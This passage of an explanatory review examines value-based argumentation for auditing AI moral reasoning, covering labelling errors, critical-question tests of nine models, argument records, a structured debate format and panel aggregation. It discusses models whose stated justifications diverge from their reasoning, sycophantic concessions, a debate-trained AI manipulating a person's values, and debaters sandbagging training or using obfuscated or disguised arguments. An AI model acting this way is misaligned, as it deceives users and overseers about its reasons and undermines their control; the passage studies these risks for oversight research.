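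Merging two values can make some rankings impossible to preserve. If someone ranks life first, budget second and freedom third, a value that combines life and freedom has no correct place in the ranking.

Splitting a value has the opposite effect, letting an audience resist an attack that used to succeed automatically. In the six-argument version of Hal's case, F (he is endangering Carla) defeats A (he may save himself) when life ranks first. If the software splits life into Hal's life and Carla's, an audience that ranks Hal's life first, Carla's second and property last accepts A and overrides F. For an audience that ranks Carla's life first, F still defeats A.

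For a single dispute, a short list of values written for that dispute is usually best, as long as the analyst fixes it before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise the analyst could keep merging and splitting values until they got the answer they preferred. An auditor comparing thousands of answers needs a general list, and should check whether the findings hold when similar values are merged.

### How labelling errors affect the verdict

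Even fairly accurate labels produce many graphs with at least one error. Suppose a graph needs eight attack labels, each with a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With the 92% accuracy that GPT-5.2 reached on arguments for and against, it would be 51%, and with 78% accuracy it would be 14%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misses one implied criticism will probably miss others like it. If each label has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance of a graph with no errors could be from 20%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

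But a faulty graph can still produce the right verdict. Once the facts are settled, the speed-camera graph has eight conflicts to label. Four are the attacks by N1 and N2, and the other four are the two-way conflicts between the arguments for cameras (C1 and C2) and those for education (E1 and E2).

For the audience that ranks budget, life, freedom and compliance in that order, N2's attack on E1 is the only one of these that would change the verdict if the software missed it. Without it, E1 ties with C1. If the software missed any one of the other seven, the verdict would still be to install cameras. N1's attack on C1 fails anyway, and missing N1's attack on C2 would give the audience a second reason for cameras. If the software misses N2's attack on E2, C1 still defeats E2. The four two-way conflicts make no difference on their own, because N2 has already defeated both arguments for education.

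The verdict can also change if the software misses both N2's attack on E2 and the conflict between C1 and E2, because nothing then excludes E2. So the verdict is right whenever the software finds N2's attack on E1 and at least one of the other two conflicts. The chance of this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 89%, even though the software gets the whole graph right only 43% of the time.

This calculation counts only missed attacks and assumes the values are right. Invented attacks can do more harm. If the software wrongly recorded that N2 attacks C1, the objection would defeat the argument for cameras, because this audience puts budget first. Pietroń and colleagues found that the most common error was treating a neutral statement as an argument, so an auditor should expect some invented attacks.

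The way to find the errors that matter is to change each label in turn and recompute the verdict. In this graph, each of the six arguments could have any of three other values, which gives 18 possible single mistakes in the value labels. Six of them change the verdict:

- C1 labelled as freedom or compliance
- N1 labelled as budget or life
- N2 labelled as freedom or compliance

A reviewer with little time should therefore check the values assigned to C1, N1 and N2, and N2's attack on E1. This list depends on the audience. For an audience that ranks freedom first, then life, budget and compliance, the decisive attack is N1's on C1. In larger graphs, the reviewer should also try changing pairs of labels, since two errors can matter together even when neither matters alone.

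Reviewers can also use a model's uncertainty to choose which labels to check. Baba and Chudziak had two models debate a label only when a first model was unsure of it. Debating 14% of the pairs in this way worked better than debating all of them. Reviewers should start with labels that are both uncertain and decisive. But Pietroń and colleagues found models' ratings of their own certainty only partly reliable, so reviewers should also check decisive labels that the model is confident about.

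Changing labels cannot reveal an argument the software missed. If it missed N2, this audience would face a tie between cameras and education, and no label in the graph would show why. Repeating the extraction may help, since Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that their graphs varied considerably between runs. An argument that appears in only some runs is worth checking against the original text.

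## Testing a model's justification with critical questions

An auditor who can still talk to the model can ask about considerations its answer left out, which the auditor could not find by checking the labels in a graph. The critical questions attached to each argumentation scheme suggest what to ask, and the model's replies show how well it can defend its justification. Nobody needs to know the right verdict in advance, so the method suits questions on which people's values differ.

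Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried this on nine language models:

1. The model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate its reasoning from its justification.
2. A judge model picks the scheme that best fits the text, from thirteen of Walton's that suit moral questions or, failing those, about 45 others. It then rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma, without adding facts.
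3. The tested model answers each question.
4. Two judge models score the answers. If they disagree about whether the defence failed, a person decides.

Steps 2 to 4 happen twice, once for the reasoning and once for the justification.

Suppose a family asks a doctor not to tell a patient that she is dying, and the model says the doctor should tell her because honesty matters. This is value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it promotes a value. One critical question for this reasoning is whether another action would promote the same value. In this case, the question might be "Could the doctor answer the patient's questions truthfully but raise the prognosis only if she asks?"

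### Govier's three criteria

The scoring uses three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. A good argument needs all of them:

- *Acceptable premises.* It is reasonable to believe them. "Patients always want to know" fails, because some don't.
- *Relevance.* The premises bear on the conclusion. The family's rudeness to the nurses has no bearing on what the patient should hear.
- *Sufficient grounds.* Together, the premises give enough reason to accept the conclusion.

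An argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds, because irrelevant premises cannot be sufficient. But premises can be acceptable and relevant without being sufficient. "Honesty matters" is an example, since the patient's peace of mind matters too. The model would also have to explain why honesty should come first in this case. A justification that depends on a value ordering therefore has to include that ordering in its grounds.

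For each answer, the judges mark each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met. They then apply the criteria to the defence as a whole, where sufficiency means dealing adequately with the critical questions. They also rate commitment, which is how far the model kept to its position. One judge's scores for one defence make up a cell, and a cell fails if any score other than commitment is the lowest possible. The average cell had about 21 scores, so one bad answer can fail an otherwise good defence.

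### How the nine models did

The 200 dilemmas came from the ambiguous moral scenarios in MoralChoice, where neither of two actions is clearly better. The researchers left out the two actions, so the models had to propose their own. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would have given 7,200 cells, but 400 were missing because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and another 22 because of refusals and software errors. Of the remaining 6,778 cells, 18.2% failed.

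| Model | Mean score (0 to 1) | Commitment (0 to 1) | Cells that failed | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justification only) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% | unknown |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
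| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Claude and Llama account for about two-thirds of the failures. The other seven models together failed in about 8% of cells. Most failures concerned sufficiency, either in single answers or across the whole defence, and almost none concerned relevance. Llama's result partly reflects a technical fault. The model often left out the marker that separates reasoning from answer, so the software treated its whole first reply as reasoning.

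Claude's mean score equals DeepSeek's, but it failed about thirteen times as often. The judges rated its individual claims as more acceptable than those of any other model except GPT-5.4, but in half of its cells they found that the defence as a whole did not adequately address the critical questions. Cautious claims could produce this pattern, because they are easy to accept but can leave a question open. But GPT-5.4 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid this tradeoff.

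The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. Most defences passed, so the judges would often agree by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.65, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The judges disagreed about 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, and chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.4 for each model. Most of the failures came from these two models, on which the judges were least reliable.

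Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested, so each graded its own defences. Henselmans and colleagues discuss this problem only for Claude, which also chose the schemes and worded the questions for every model. Favouritism can't explain Claude's high failure rate, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude failed itself. GPT-5.4's low failure rate also looks reliable, since the judges disagreed about only 0.5% of its defences. Its lead in mean score is less certain because that average includes the marks it gave itself.

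### Whether the justification matches the reasoning

All eight models with readable reasoning defended that reasoning better than they defended their justifications, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale for answers to individual questions. The researchers favor the explanation that a model sets out drawbacks and tradeoffs while it is deciding, then plays them down for the reader.

The experiment also gave the reasoning an advantage. Hidden reasoning is not normally part of the conversation, so the researchers had to paste it back in before asking about it. A model defending its reasoning could therefore see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. Henselmans and colleagues reply that the gap did not depend on the length of the reasoning. GLM had the longest reasoning relative to its justification, yet the smallest gap on overall scores.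 Claude's reasoning was shorter than its justification and still did better.

This reply shows that length alone is not the cause, but a short extra text can also help. The researchers acknowledge they have not ruled this out, and suggest pasting the justification back in the same way as a control. For Claude and Gemini, they also had only summaries of the reasoning, written by the provider's software. A gap of 0.03 is too small to be strong evidence until someone runs the control.

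The change of scheme between reasoning and justification matters more to an auditor. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme, used in about 72% of reasoning texts and 67% of justifications. Argument from consequences, which judges an action by its results, rose from about 8% of reasoning texts to 16% of justifications. Reasoning and justification used the same scheme on 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for readers. If so, anyone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how often models decide by weighing consequences.

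Some of the mismatches are probably labelling errors. Claude labelled every text, and the study does not report how often it would give the same text the same label twice. Smaller models, at least, can be poor at this kind of task. In tests by Ajjour and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model averaged a macro F1 of only 0.23 to 0.27 across five reasoning tasks, including sorting arguments into seven schemes. The 80% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because one scheme is so common that unrelated labels would match about half the time. But the share of arguments from consequences doubled, which random errors would not cause, so the drift is probably real unless Claude tends to label shorter texts as arguments from consequences.

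The drift also makes values harder to extract. "Tell her, so that she can say goodbye to her children" is an argument from a consequence with no stated value. The underlying value might be family, autonomy or honesty. The auditor can ask the model what makes that outcome good, but the answer may include a value that played no part in the model's decision.

### Whether a good defence shows good reasoning

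Henselmans and colleagues draw on a 2026 *Nature* article by Haas and colleagues, which separates moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally relevant reasons). They argue that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should collapse when someone challenges the individual steps of its argument. None of the nine models did, so they conclude that the strongest version of the imitation hypothesis is false for these dilemmas.

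Good answers to critical questions do not show that a model's justification gives the real reasons for its verdict. Language models are trained on a vast number of arguments, including replies to the kinds of objection these questions raise, so a model could answer them well whatever led it to its verdict. A barrister can do the same for a client she believes is guilty. Carro and colleagues' experiment with debates on moral dilemmas gives some support for this, since an AI judge rated models' arguments as better when the models defended the side they had not favoured.

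The study needed a control in which each model defends a verdict it did not reach. If models scored as well with assigned verdicts as with their own, the scores would measure skill in arguing. Henselmans and colleagues mention related work in which the same models gave incoherent moral verdicts when acting as agents. They infer that a model can defend a verdict without being able to hold a stable one. This inference is hard to reconcile with treating a good defence as evidence of competence.

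They can also make the more modest claim that the test at least catches defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises, however fluent the model is. This is true, but the test catches very few. Judges found a contradiction or an abandoned position in 144 cells, or 2.1%. The test also depends on judges noticing the mistake.

There is some reason to doubt that they would. Many fallacies are misuses of a legitimate scheme. Citing a talk-show host on climate change has the same form as citing a climatologist, and fails only on the critical question of whether the source is an expert. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested whether software can tell such pairs apart. For each fallacious argument, they had a model write a sound one of similar length on the same topic, using the same scheme.

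A trained classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound arguments in an existing benchmark as fallacious, but 58.9% of these matched ones. When the sound argument used a different scheme from the fallacy, the classifier usually named the sound argument's scheme. It had learned to recognise schemes but not to check whether an argument answers its critical question. Three language models with no training on the benchmark showed the same pattern.

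Henselmans and colleagues' judges had an easier task, because they could see each question next to its answer. But the main check on the judges was whether they agreed with each other, and two judges can agree because both rate an answer highly for being well formed. A better check would test whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one when both answer the same question in the same style and at the same length.

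A good defence is still useful to the person who receives the justification, because it gives them answers to the obvious objections that they can judge for themselves. A court's written judgment can likewise be sound whatever first inclined the judge towards it. But an auditor who wants to know what produced the model's verdict needs to change the possible causes and check whether the verdict changes.

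### When the model concedes a point

Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps" (1.3 per 100 words, compared with 0.9). They also contained more expressions such as "I think" and "unclear". When questioned, the models mostly qualified their claims and rarely withdrew them.

Softening a position under questioning is not obviously a fault. As Henselmans and colleagues explain, Walton and his co-author Erik Krabbe held that a discussion becomes pointless if one side avoids commitment whenever a difficulty arises, or if it never gives way. Commitment therefore does not count towards failure. This only partly solves the problem, because the commitment score correlates with overall sufficiency (0.49), so a model that softened its position still tended to lose marks. In dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity, a more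 tentative verdict after hard questions may well be the better one. Claude had the lowest commitment score, and the scoring cannot show whether it was being evasive or honest.

Henselmans and colleagues accept this, saying that whether a concession is justified is a moral question, which the structure of an argument cannot settle. In their view, conceding looks like failure here only because the model is addressing nobody in particular. If it were answering someone affected by its decision, who could accept or reject what it offered, a concession could be a step towards agreement. They therefore want tests that involve the people affected.

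It would help if those people took part, because they know things the model doesn't, such as what the patient would want. But their acceptance is a poor measure of whether a concession was right. The family in the doctor's case would be pleased if the model gave in to them, whether or not it should. Henselmans and colleagues want sycophantic concessions to lose marks, but acceptance alone can't identify them.

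They also say that an existing test for sycophancy, which pressures a model to abandon its answer, requires a known right answer. A tester could avoid this requirement by controlling the quality of the objection. In the doctor's case, the tester might object that the patient has asked not to be told, although the scenario includes no such request, or that the news will cause her great distress. A competent model should reject the first objection and grant the second, whichever verdict it favours.

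Value-based argumentation suggests how to score the reply to the second objection. The model can grant that the news will distress the patient and still recommend telling her, because it ranks honesty above avoiding distress. That ranking overrides the objection, so the concession shouldn't lower the model's score. The reply also gives the auditor a stated preference to check against the model's verdicts in other cases. But if the patient has asked not to be told, and the model agrees that this matters more than honesty, its argument is defeated and it should withdraw the recommendation. A reply deserves a low mark if it adds "perhaps" and leaves it unclear whether the recommendation stands.

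### Whether models can write the questions

Henselmans and colleagues mostly used published questions, which the judge model only had to adapt. No list covers every weakness, so an auditor would also want a model that can find the weak point in a particular argument and ask about it.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) introduces a test of the ability to generate critical questions, built from 220 extracts from US presidential debates, a BBC radio programme and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about the extracts. They labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the extract, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if, for instance, it was about a claim the speaker had not made. Agreement between labellers was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance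 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test extracts. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 56.65% useful questions across three automatic scoring methods. These methods compared each new question with those already labelled and counted it as not useful if it matched none of them, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. About half of the questions from two Qwen models followed two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker gives for a claim.

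Thirteen teams tried to do better in a 2025 competition on the same test extracts. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning score of 67.6%, against 52.9% for the better of two baseline models. The winner's automatic score was only 50.0% before people checked the questions that had no match. Some mistakes were basic. When a debate moderator in one extract accused Donald Trump of having lied for years, many systems wrote questions for Trump instead of challenging the moderator's accusation.

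Three of the top four teams found it helpful to tell the model which schemes an extract used, but doing so also made the questions more alike. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) reports the winning team's development tests, in which 56.5% of questions were useful with the schemes and 57.7% without them. Choosing from a mixture of both kinds gave 62.4%. An auditor should therefore ask the standard questions and also allow others.

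Favero and colleagues also found that choosing questions was harder than writing them. One small model wrote eight questions for each extract, and a second picked three of them.

| How the three questions were picked | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.9% |
| By the second model | 59.3% |
| By someone who knew the labels | 93.5% |

The first model nearly always wrote enough good questions, but the second could hardly identify them. Calvo Figueras and Agerri got a similar result when they used models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. The models' agreement with people never rose above 0.1, barely better than chance. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking all eight questions, but then has more answers to read.

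These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Later work has mostly moved to other settings. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a model trained to ask critical questions about research papers. Training it to copy good examples did not help, so its developers used reinforcement learning. They first tried leading commercial models as raters, but those predicted people's ratings poorly, so they used a reward model based on people's ratings instead. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a writing tutor that reuses the winning team's design, with several question-writers and a judge that picks one question to discuss with the student. In *CRITICS* (2026), Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues still call the automatic writing of critical questions "a largely unexplored task".

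### Keeping a record of the questions

The questions and answers are more useful to an auditor if the system stores them in a standard form. Chang and Chang (2026) propose one for AI agents in *TRACE*. Each record contains a claim, its premises and evidence, the argument scheme, the objections and a verdict. The agent may not save a memory or approve a plan without a record. Corrections go in as new entries, so nobody can quietly rewrite the original.

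Once the argument's scheme is known, the software looks up the scheme's critical questions and records which ones the argument answers, which it leaves unanswered and which defeat it. Coverage is the number of questions answered divided by the number that apply. If a more exact method can settle a question, the software uses that method instead. For example, it would use a statistical test of cause and effect to determine whether a third factor explains a correlation.

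Chang and Chang work through the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take them do better at maths. The argument moves from a correlation to a cause, and then from a good consequence to a policy. One critical question about the first step is whether family income explains both the lessons and the scores. One about the second is whether maths tutoring would work better. The original sentence contains no answers to the critical questions, so its coverage is zero. The record marks the correlation as provisionally accepted, the cause as deferred until there is better evidence, and the recommendation as rejected in its current form.

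Any one-sentence argument will get a coverage score close to zero, however good it is, unless its author can reply. Counting every unanswered question against the argument also puts the whole burden of proof on the person making it, which Walton and Godden thought right only for some questions. Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a model could raise its score by replying briefly to everything. Govier's criteria would help because they apply to each answer separately.

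TRACE could also record value tradeoffs, but the main fields that Chang and Chang list do not include a value ordering. Without one, a record could show that a model answered the question about side effects, but not which preference its answer relied on. Adding a field for the value behind each argument and another for the value ordering would let a reader recompute the verdict.

Chang and Chang offer no experimental evidence that the records improve decisions, and say their contribution is the design. To test it, they propose checking that a judge who sees only the record can reach the same verdict, and that removing the decisive evidence changes that verdict. They also propose running two identical agents for several weeks, one of which must write a record before it saves anything to memory, and comparing their errors.

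## A debate format that separates facts from value preferences

Critical questions can also organise an argument while it is still going on. In the original AI debate proposal, the verdict does not show whether the judge believed the winner's facts or shared its values. A debate could keep these apart as follows:

1. Before the debate, the organiser fixes a short list of values and defines each one.
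2. Each debater puts its arguments in the five-part action scheme, so that every argument has a stated value.
3. The debaters use the critical questions to challenge each other's facts. The judge rules on each dispute and removes the arguments that fail.
4. Software lists the remaining attacks as pairs of values.
5. The judge applies a value ordering and reports the verdict, the preferences that decided it and the overridden arguments.

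This format combines published parts and has not itself been tested, so evidence that one part works does not show that the whole format works. Its scheme, its questions and its practice of settling facts first are from Atkinson and Bench-Capon. The defeat rule, which determines which attacks succeed, is from Bench-Capon, and the contest between two systems is from Irving and colleagues.

### A worked case

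Ruth asks whether her 84-year-old father, who has fallen twice this year, should move from his flat into a care home. The organiser lists four values: safety, company, independence and savings. One debater argues for the move and the other against it:

- M1 (safety): Move him, so that staff can reach him quickly after a fall.
- M2 (company): Move him, so that he has people to talk to.
- N1 (independence): Don't move him, because the home would decide when he eats and goes to bed.
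- N2 (savings): Don't move him, because the fees would use up his savings.

N1 and N2 each attack M1 and M2. The attacks go one way, as in the speed-camera graph. If no argument for moving survives, he stays in his flat.

The debaters then raise three disputes of fact. The debater against the move challenges M2 with question 3, whether the action would achieve its goal, and points out that he is too deaf to follow a conversation in a busy lounge. Ruth confirms this, so the judge removes M2. The same debater challenges M1 with question 7, whether another action would promote the same value, and suggests an alarm pendant. The other debater replies that he owns one and was not wearing it either time he fell, and the judge accepts the reply. Finally, the debater for the move asks question 2, whether the fees would use up his savings. The home has not quoted a price, so the judge cannot rule.

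The two remaining value conflicts are between safety and independence and between safety and savings. M1 survives only if safety ranks above both. No surviving argument uses the value of company, so it no longer matters, and the other three values can be ordered in six ways. For now, the table covers the case where N2 is true.

| Value ordering | Verdict | Deciding preferences | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
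| safety first (two orderings) | move | safety over independence, and safety over savings | N1, N2 |
| independence, safety, savings | stay | independence over safety | none |
| savings, safety, independence | stay | savings over safety | none |
| safety last (two orderings) | stay | independence over safety or savings over safety (either is enough) | none |

If Ruth ranks safety first, the judge can tell her that her father should move even though he will lose control of his day and may use up his savings. One objection is technically overridden in each of the two middle rows as well, because N2's attack on M1 fails when independence ranks first and N1's fails when savings rank first. The last column leaves these out because calling them overridden would suggest that he is moving despite them, when he is staying.

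The missing price matters for only one of the six orderings. Someone who ranks savings first, safety second and independence third would keep him at home if N2 is true and move him if it is false, so they should get a quote before deciding. The judge can therefore leave a factual dispute open until it is clear that the answer would change the verdict.

### Where the ordering comes from

One way to handle the ordering is to leave it open and report a verdict for each audience, as the table does. This suits advice, because Ruth can find her own ranking in the table. It suits a court or a training run less well, because both need a single winner. The table also becomes hard to read when many value pairs remain.

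Publishing an ordering of values before the debate gives one verdict and stops the judge from choosing one to fit the result they want. Past decisions can supply the ordering. In the New York case of Pierson v Post (1805), one man was hunting a fox when another killed it and carried it off. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that the court ruled against the hunter because it valued clear law over encouraging a useful activity. They add that such preferences change over time and differ between jurisdictions, so a published ordering would need regular review.

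Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, give an example of what can go wrong. Chris wants his bank to refund a payment that he says he did not authorise. The court ranks customer protection first, followed by compliance with the law, fairness, security and due diligence. Chris's claim has the top value and every argument for the bank has a lower one, so none of them can defeat it. Prajescu and Confalonieri remark that the framework shows from the beginning which party is preferred, before the court has considered all the arguments. They think the bank could still win with very strong evidence, for instance of gross negligence.

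But the defeat rule ignores evidence. The graph already contains an argument that Chris negligently shared his credentials, but its value, due diligence, ranks last. The opposing claim, that someone hacked his account, has the value of customer protection. The value ordering therefore determines whether Chris shared his credentials or was hacked, which is a question of fact. If the judge ruled on the facts first and found that Chris had shared his credentials, that finding would defeat his claim under the same ordering. A published ordering would still favour one side, as any known law does, but it would no longer determine the facts.

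A third possibility is to ask the person affected, who in Ruth's case is her father. Whether this is right depends partly on whether they are engaged in persuasion or deliberation. In a persuasion dialogue, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say, the person being persuaded determines the ordering of values, because people accept an argument only if it works on their own values. If the decision is her father's, Ruth has to persuade him using his ranking, and M1 will fail if he puts independence first. If Ruth would have to sell her house to pay the fees, they are deliberating. In a deliberation, neither side can impose an ordering, and part of the purpose is to find one that everyone can accept.

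Inferring her father's ranking from his past choices would be risky, because different rankings can lead to the same choice. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give an example from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Someone who refuses a low offer might care more about equality than about money, or might want to punish an insult. It is better to ask her father directly, and the list of value pairs limits this to two questions, one about safety and independence and one about safety and savings. He should answer before he hears the verdict, or he may choose the ranking that gives him the answer he wants.

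Finally, the debaters could argue over how to order the values. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* describes a game in which a defender makes a claim and a challenger attacks it. Only the challenger may rank one value above another, because the defender has to convince the challenger. Each ranking is binding, and so is anything that follows from it. If Ruth's father, as challenger, ranks independence above safety and safety above savings, he cannot later rank savings above independence.

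In this game, a challenger who can choose any ranking of values can resist every claim that is not acceptable under every ranking. Bench-Capon therefore suggests an extended version in which both sides have claims to defend. Suppose Ruth's father also thinks that his sister should stop living alone after her stroke, for her own safety. To defend that view, he must rank safety above independence, which removes his best objection to moving himself. He could reply that her condition is worse than his, but the defeat rule cannot account for this difference.

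Bench-Capon notes that people often start with an uncontroversial case to establish what the audience values, then use the answer to win a harder one. He also accepts that speakers may use arguments they do not find persuasive themselves, as long as they believe the conclusion for other reasons. Both tactics are more worrying in an AI system trained to win. Such a system would have a reason to change what Ruth's father cares about, and it might be far better at this than Ruth. For personal advice, it is safest to ask the person whose decision it is how they rank the values, and to argue about the ranking only if they ask.

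### Panels whose members rank values differently

A panel of judges can agree on the facts and still rank values differently. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) compare two ways for such a panel to reach a collective view. It can combine its members' rankings into one, or it can vote on each attack and keep those that enough members think succeed.

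Their example is a proposal to ban diesel cars, which promotes the environment. One objection, based on fairness, is that artisans could not afford new cars. A reply, also based on fairness, is that the government could subsidise electric ones. An economic argument, that there is no money for extra costs, attacks this reply. Other arguments concern charging stations and fall under the value of infrastructure. The verdicts below follow from the experts' rankings.

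| Expert | Ranking | Ban diesel cars? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | no |
| 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | yes |
| 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | yes |
| Combined | economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | no |

The combined ranking uses the Borda rule, which gives a value one point for every value that an expert ranks below it. Economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. The ban is rejected under this ranking, although two of the three experts support it. Voting on each attack gives the same result. Experts 1 and 3 rank fairness above the environment, so a majority thinks the cost to artisans defeats the ban. Experts 1 and 2 rank the economy above fairness, so a majority thinks the lack of money defeats the subsidy. Together, these two votes lead to the ban being rejected,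 but only Expert 1 agrees with both.

The combined verdict can also depend on a preference that is irrelevant to the dispute. Lisowski and colleagues point out that Expert 2 could swap fairness and infrastructure in her ranking without changing her view of any attack, because no attack in the graph connects those two values. But the swap would leave fairness and the environment tied on 4 points, and the tie-breaking rule in the example puts the environment first. The cost to artisans would then no longer defeat the ban, and the panel would approve it.

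Voting on attacks avoids this problem but can produce a result that no ranking of the values explains. Suppose the graph contains attacks between every pair of three values: safety, independence and savings. One judge ranks them in that order, a second ranks independence, savings and safety, and a third ranks savings, safety and independence. Majorities then prefer safety to independence, independence to savings, and savings to safety.

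Lisowski and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general when there are at least three values. Suppose a method for combining the judges' views of the attacks meets three conditions:

- It keeps every attack that all the judges think succeeds.
- It decides each attack only by looking at which judges think that attack succeeds.
- Its result always fits some ranking of the values.

The only method that meets all three is to always copy the same judge. The proof uses Arrow's theorem, which shows a similar limit for voting on ranked options.

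With only two values, the panel can vote on which one matters more. With three or more, it may have to choose between a verdict that most members support and a verdict that a single ranking explains. A panel that needs a decision could vote on the verdict and publish each member's ranking, so that readers would see the disagreement that a combined ranking would hide.

The panel may also want to know how much its members disagree. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) defines a person's satisfaction with a set of conclusions as the share of arguments on which the set matches their own view. The minimum degree of agreement is the satisfaction of the least satisfied person, under the set of conclusions that makes this figure highest. Similar measures use the mean or median satisfaction.

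Suppose Ruth ranks safety first, while her father ranks independence first, then safety, then savings. She accepts M1, N1 and N2, and he accepts only N1 and N2. Their minimum agreement is two-thirds, although they disagree completely about whether he should move. Kampik and Nieves let the user choose which arguments to count, and if Ruth counts only M1, minimum agreement falls to zero. A panel should therefore measure agreement on the arguments for action separately from agreement on the drawbacks. The method can also show how much one value contributes to a disagreement. In one of their examples, with three people, removing one value raises minimum agreement from a half to three-quarters.

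### How a debater could exploit the format

The value labels give debaters something new to manipulate. Suppose both debaters know that safety ranks first. The debater against the move can set independence aside and offer a different argument:

- N3 (safety): Don't move him, because he might trip in an unfamiliar room.

N3 has the same value as M1, so its attack succeeds under every ordering and the man stays in his flat. N3 would fail questions 2 and 3, which are about the consequences of the action, if the risk were imaginary, and question 4 if the goal had nothing to do with safety. But if the risk is real but tiny, N3 passes all three, because a VAF does not record how much safety is at stake. The judge also needs to ask whether the man would be safer overall in the flat or in the home. That turns the conflict within one value into a dispute about facts, which the judge can settle before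 applying the ordering.

The debater for the move could respond by splitting safety into "quick rescue" and "avoiding falls", then claiming that quick rescue matters more. N3's attack on M1 would then fail. The split moves N3 from critical question 8, whether the action has a side effect that demotes the same value, to question 9, whether it has one that demotes a different value. An objection under question 8 succeeds for every audience, but the success of one under question 9 depends on how the audience ranks the values.

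Question 16, on whether a value is legitimate, is little help because both new values are sensible. A better defence is to give any new subdivision the same rank as the original value, so that attacks between the two halves still succeed.

Disguising a value claim as a fact may be the most powerful move, because every audience ranks truth first. "He isn't safe living alone" sounds factual, and if the judge accepts it as a fact, no argument about independence can defeat it. When considering Question 1, whether the circumstances are as described, the judge should ask what evidence would settle the matter. Records could show that he fell twice and once lay on the floor for three hours, but not that this risk is too high for a man who wants to stay at home. The judge should accept what the records show as fact and send back the claim that the risk is too high for a value label. None of the seventeen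 questions directly addresses whether a supposed fact is really a value judgement, so the format needs to add one that does.

Hiding the ordering until both debaters have fixed their labels would make the first two tactics harder, because neither would know which value to claim or which half of a split value would rank higher. In training, a developer could draw a new ordering at random for each debate. Hiding the ordering would not stop a debater from presenting a value judgement as a fact.

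### What the theory of debate guarantees

The formal results on debate apply to questions that have a correct answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. It assumes a fixed yes-or-no function that both debaters and the judge know. A debate is valid if the honest debater can always force the right outcome, whatever the other debater does.

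The main technique is cross-examination. One debater writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to one wrong step. The judge reads which step it is and checks only that step. For a computation of *m* simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

Step 5 of the format is a problem of this kind. Once the judge has fixed the graph and the ordering, each argument is either accepted or rejected, as long as no cycles remain after the failed attacks are removed. One debater could label every argument, and the other could point to a label that is wrong. The judge would then check only that argument and its attackers, which would save a lot of work if the graph had thousands of arguments. But the theorem does not help to choose the ordering. If the organiser leaves it open, each audience has its own function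 and its own right answer, and if the debaters argue over it, they are arguing about which function to compute.

The factual stage depends on further assumptions. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case leaves out value judgements, list several:

- The human judgements used in training are accurate enough.
- The models do not hold back good strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced.
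- Neither debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that would take both of them too much computation to find.
- Small errors in estimated probabilities do not change the final answer.

They also warn that a debater might define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. A debater could do the same with value labels, for example by using "safety" to mean avoiding falls in one argument and quick rescue in another. Fixed definitions make this easier to spot, but only if the judge compares the arguments.

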